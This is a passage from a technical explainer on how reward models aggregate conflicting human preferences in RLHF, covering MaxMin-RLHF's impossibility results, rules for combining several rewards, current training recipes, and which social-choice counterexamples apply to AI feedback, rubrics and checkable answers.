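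Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many more annotators. A majority vote among five random annotators matches a 55% population majority only 59% of the time, and a vote among 101 matches it about 84% of the time. If each pair in the compromise example has its own panel, the panels need at least nine members for A to win both its contests more often than B wins both of its own.

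### One reward for several groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a different impossibility result, about groups that want different things. They assume a linear reward with feature vectors no longer than D. Let η(u) be group u's share of the annotators. The distance between the weights fitted to everyone and the weights that suit group u is at least

ε(1 − η(u)) / (4D),

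where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preference distributions. If one group contains 80% of annotators and the other 20%, the bound is four times as large for the smaller group.

A second theorem gives a lower bound on the alignment gap, which is how much worse the policy serves a group than a policy trained for that group alone would. The bound grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

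This result holds even without cycles. With only two responses, a reward can reproduce the population's 80–20 split exactly and still match neither group's own reward. If two groups' ideal policies differ, any method that gives everyone the same policy, whether or not it uses a reward, must leave at least one group with a policy that falls short of its ideal.

The researchers tested a single reward model on two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4.

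| Ratio of group sizes | Accuracy for larger group | Accuracy for smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 2:1, the model already predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately than a coin toss would.

Their remedy learns several reward models by assigning each annotator to the model that best fits their choices, refitting each model to its annotators, and repeating. It then trains the policy to maximise the average reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. In one test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the resulting policy beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A policy trained on a single reward model achieved 55.1% and 45.1% when the groups' data was split 10:1, and 56.0% and 52.0% when it was balanced, so unequal group sizes explain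 much of the difference. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, which covered only 50 prompts.

### Choosing whom to serve

A system that learns several rewards still needs a rule for combining them. Suppose 80% of users prefer A and 20% prefer B, and each user values their favourite at 1 and the other response at 0. Without a KL penalty, different rules give very different results.

| Method | How often the model produces A |
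|---|---|
| Single reward or Nash policy | 100% |
| Matching the groups' shares | 80% |
| Maximising the lowest group's reward | 50% |
| A separate model for each group | 100% for one group, 0% for the other |

The 50% result would be the same if only 1% of users preferred B. It also depends on an arbitrary choice, because comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an additive constant. If we add 1 to both of the smaller group's scores, its predicted choices do not change, but the larger group now has the lower reward unless the model produces only A, so the max–min policy becomes to always produce A.

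Xiao and colleagues' strongest requirement is to match the groups' shares. They divide annotators into groups that each fit a Bradley–Terry model, and average the groups' ideal distributions, weighted by group size. They prove that standard reward modelling does not always produce this weighted average, which in the compromise example is A 55%, B 45% and C nothing.

They also state that the result does not depend on how annotators are grouped, but this needs a stricter condition than fitting the pairwise shares. For example, if one annotator ranks A ≻ B ≻ C and another ranks C ≻ B ≻ A, they split evenly on every pair, so as one group they give each response a third. As two separate groups, they give A and C half each and B nothing. The claim holds if each group's full rankings follow the Luce model. The target is then each response's share of first places, which Kim and colleagues show cannot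 be recovered exactly from pairwise comparisons.

Fitting a separate reward to each person resolves cycles that come from pooling different people's preferences, but not cycles within one person's choices. Developers must also still decide which requests to refuse regardless of what a user prefers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward fitted to the pooled preferences of unrepresentative contractors already contains an implicit rule for combining preferences. Personalisation, max–min training and Nash learning make that rule more explicit, but the survey does not present all of these methods as settled practice.

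### What developers train on now

Developers of the most complex models do not publish full details of their training, so the clearest evidence comes from the published recipes that Lambert describes in the November 2026 edition of his book. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. DeepSeek R1 relied much more on checkable answers, but its final stage also used preference reward models for general requests.

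For several 2026 models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, developers first train specialist models in different domains. They then train a final model to imitate the specialists' predictions on responses that the final model generates.

Much of the preference data now comes from language models. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs at least a dollar and an AI comparison less than a cent. He expects that AI feedback will never fully replace human data, and reports that NVIDIA combines the two. Anthropic still uses constitutional AI, which relies on written principles, for Claude. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, and has trained reasoning models to consult its written policies.

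For open-ended tasks, developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a response. A language model assesses each criterion, and the results are combined into a single reward (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026).

### Which counterexamples carry over

The next table shows which problems can arise with each kind of reward, assuming that rubrics have fixed, positive weights and that the judge scores each response separately and consistently.

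| Source of the reward | Cycle | Compromise example | Effect of near-copies | Unanimous preference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI comparisons using principles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rubric | Between criteria | Between criteria | No | No |
| Checkable answer | No | No | No | No |

Written principles can replace annotators in the counterexamples. In constitutional AI, the judging model may receive a randomly chosen principle for each comparison. If three principles are equally likely to be chosen and rank the responses A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B, the labels reproduce the cycle example. Halpern and colleagues add that choosing the principles is itself a way of combining people's preferences, and that someone must still decide what to do when principles conflict.

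A rubric with graded scores works much like Borda. Suppose three criteria have weights of 50, 5 and 45 and rank the responses as the three groups do in the compromise example. If each criterion awards points by rank, as Borda does, B wins even though criteria with 55% of the weight favour A. But the developer chose these weights and can change them. Near-copies have no effect because the judge scores each response separately, and a response that is better on every criterion always gets a higher total.

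Some rubric systems reintroduce comparisons. *C2* (2026) uses pairwise preferences to train both the model that writes rubrics and the model that applies them, so conflicts in those preferences can influence the criteria as well as the judgements.

Rewarding checkable answers for correctness avoids all four problems because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. But all correct answers get the same score, so the reward doesn't favour clearer explanations. Developers who add rewards for style or length must again choose weights. For a question such as "Is it safe to run every day?", no simple check can show whether a plain yes, a balanced paragraph or a list of warnings is the best answer.
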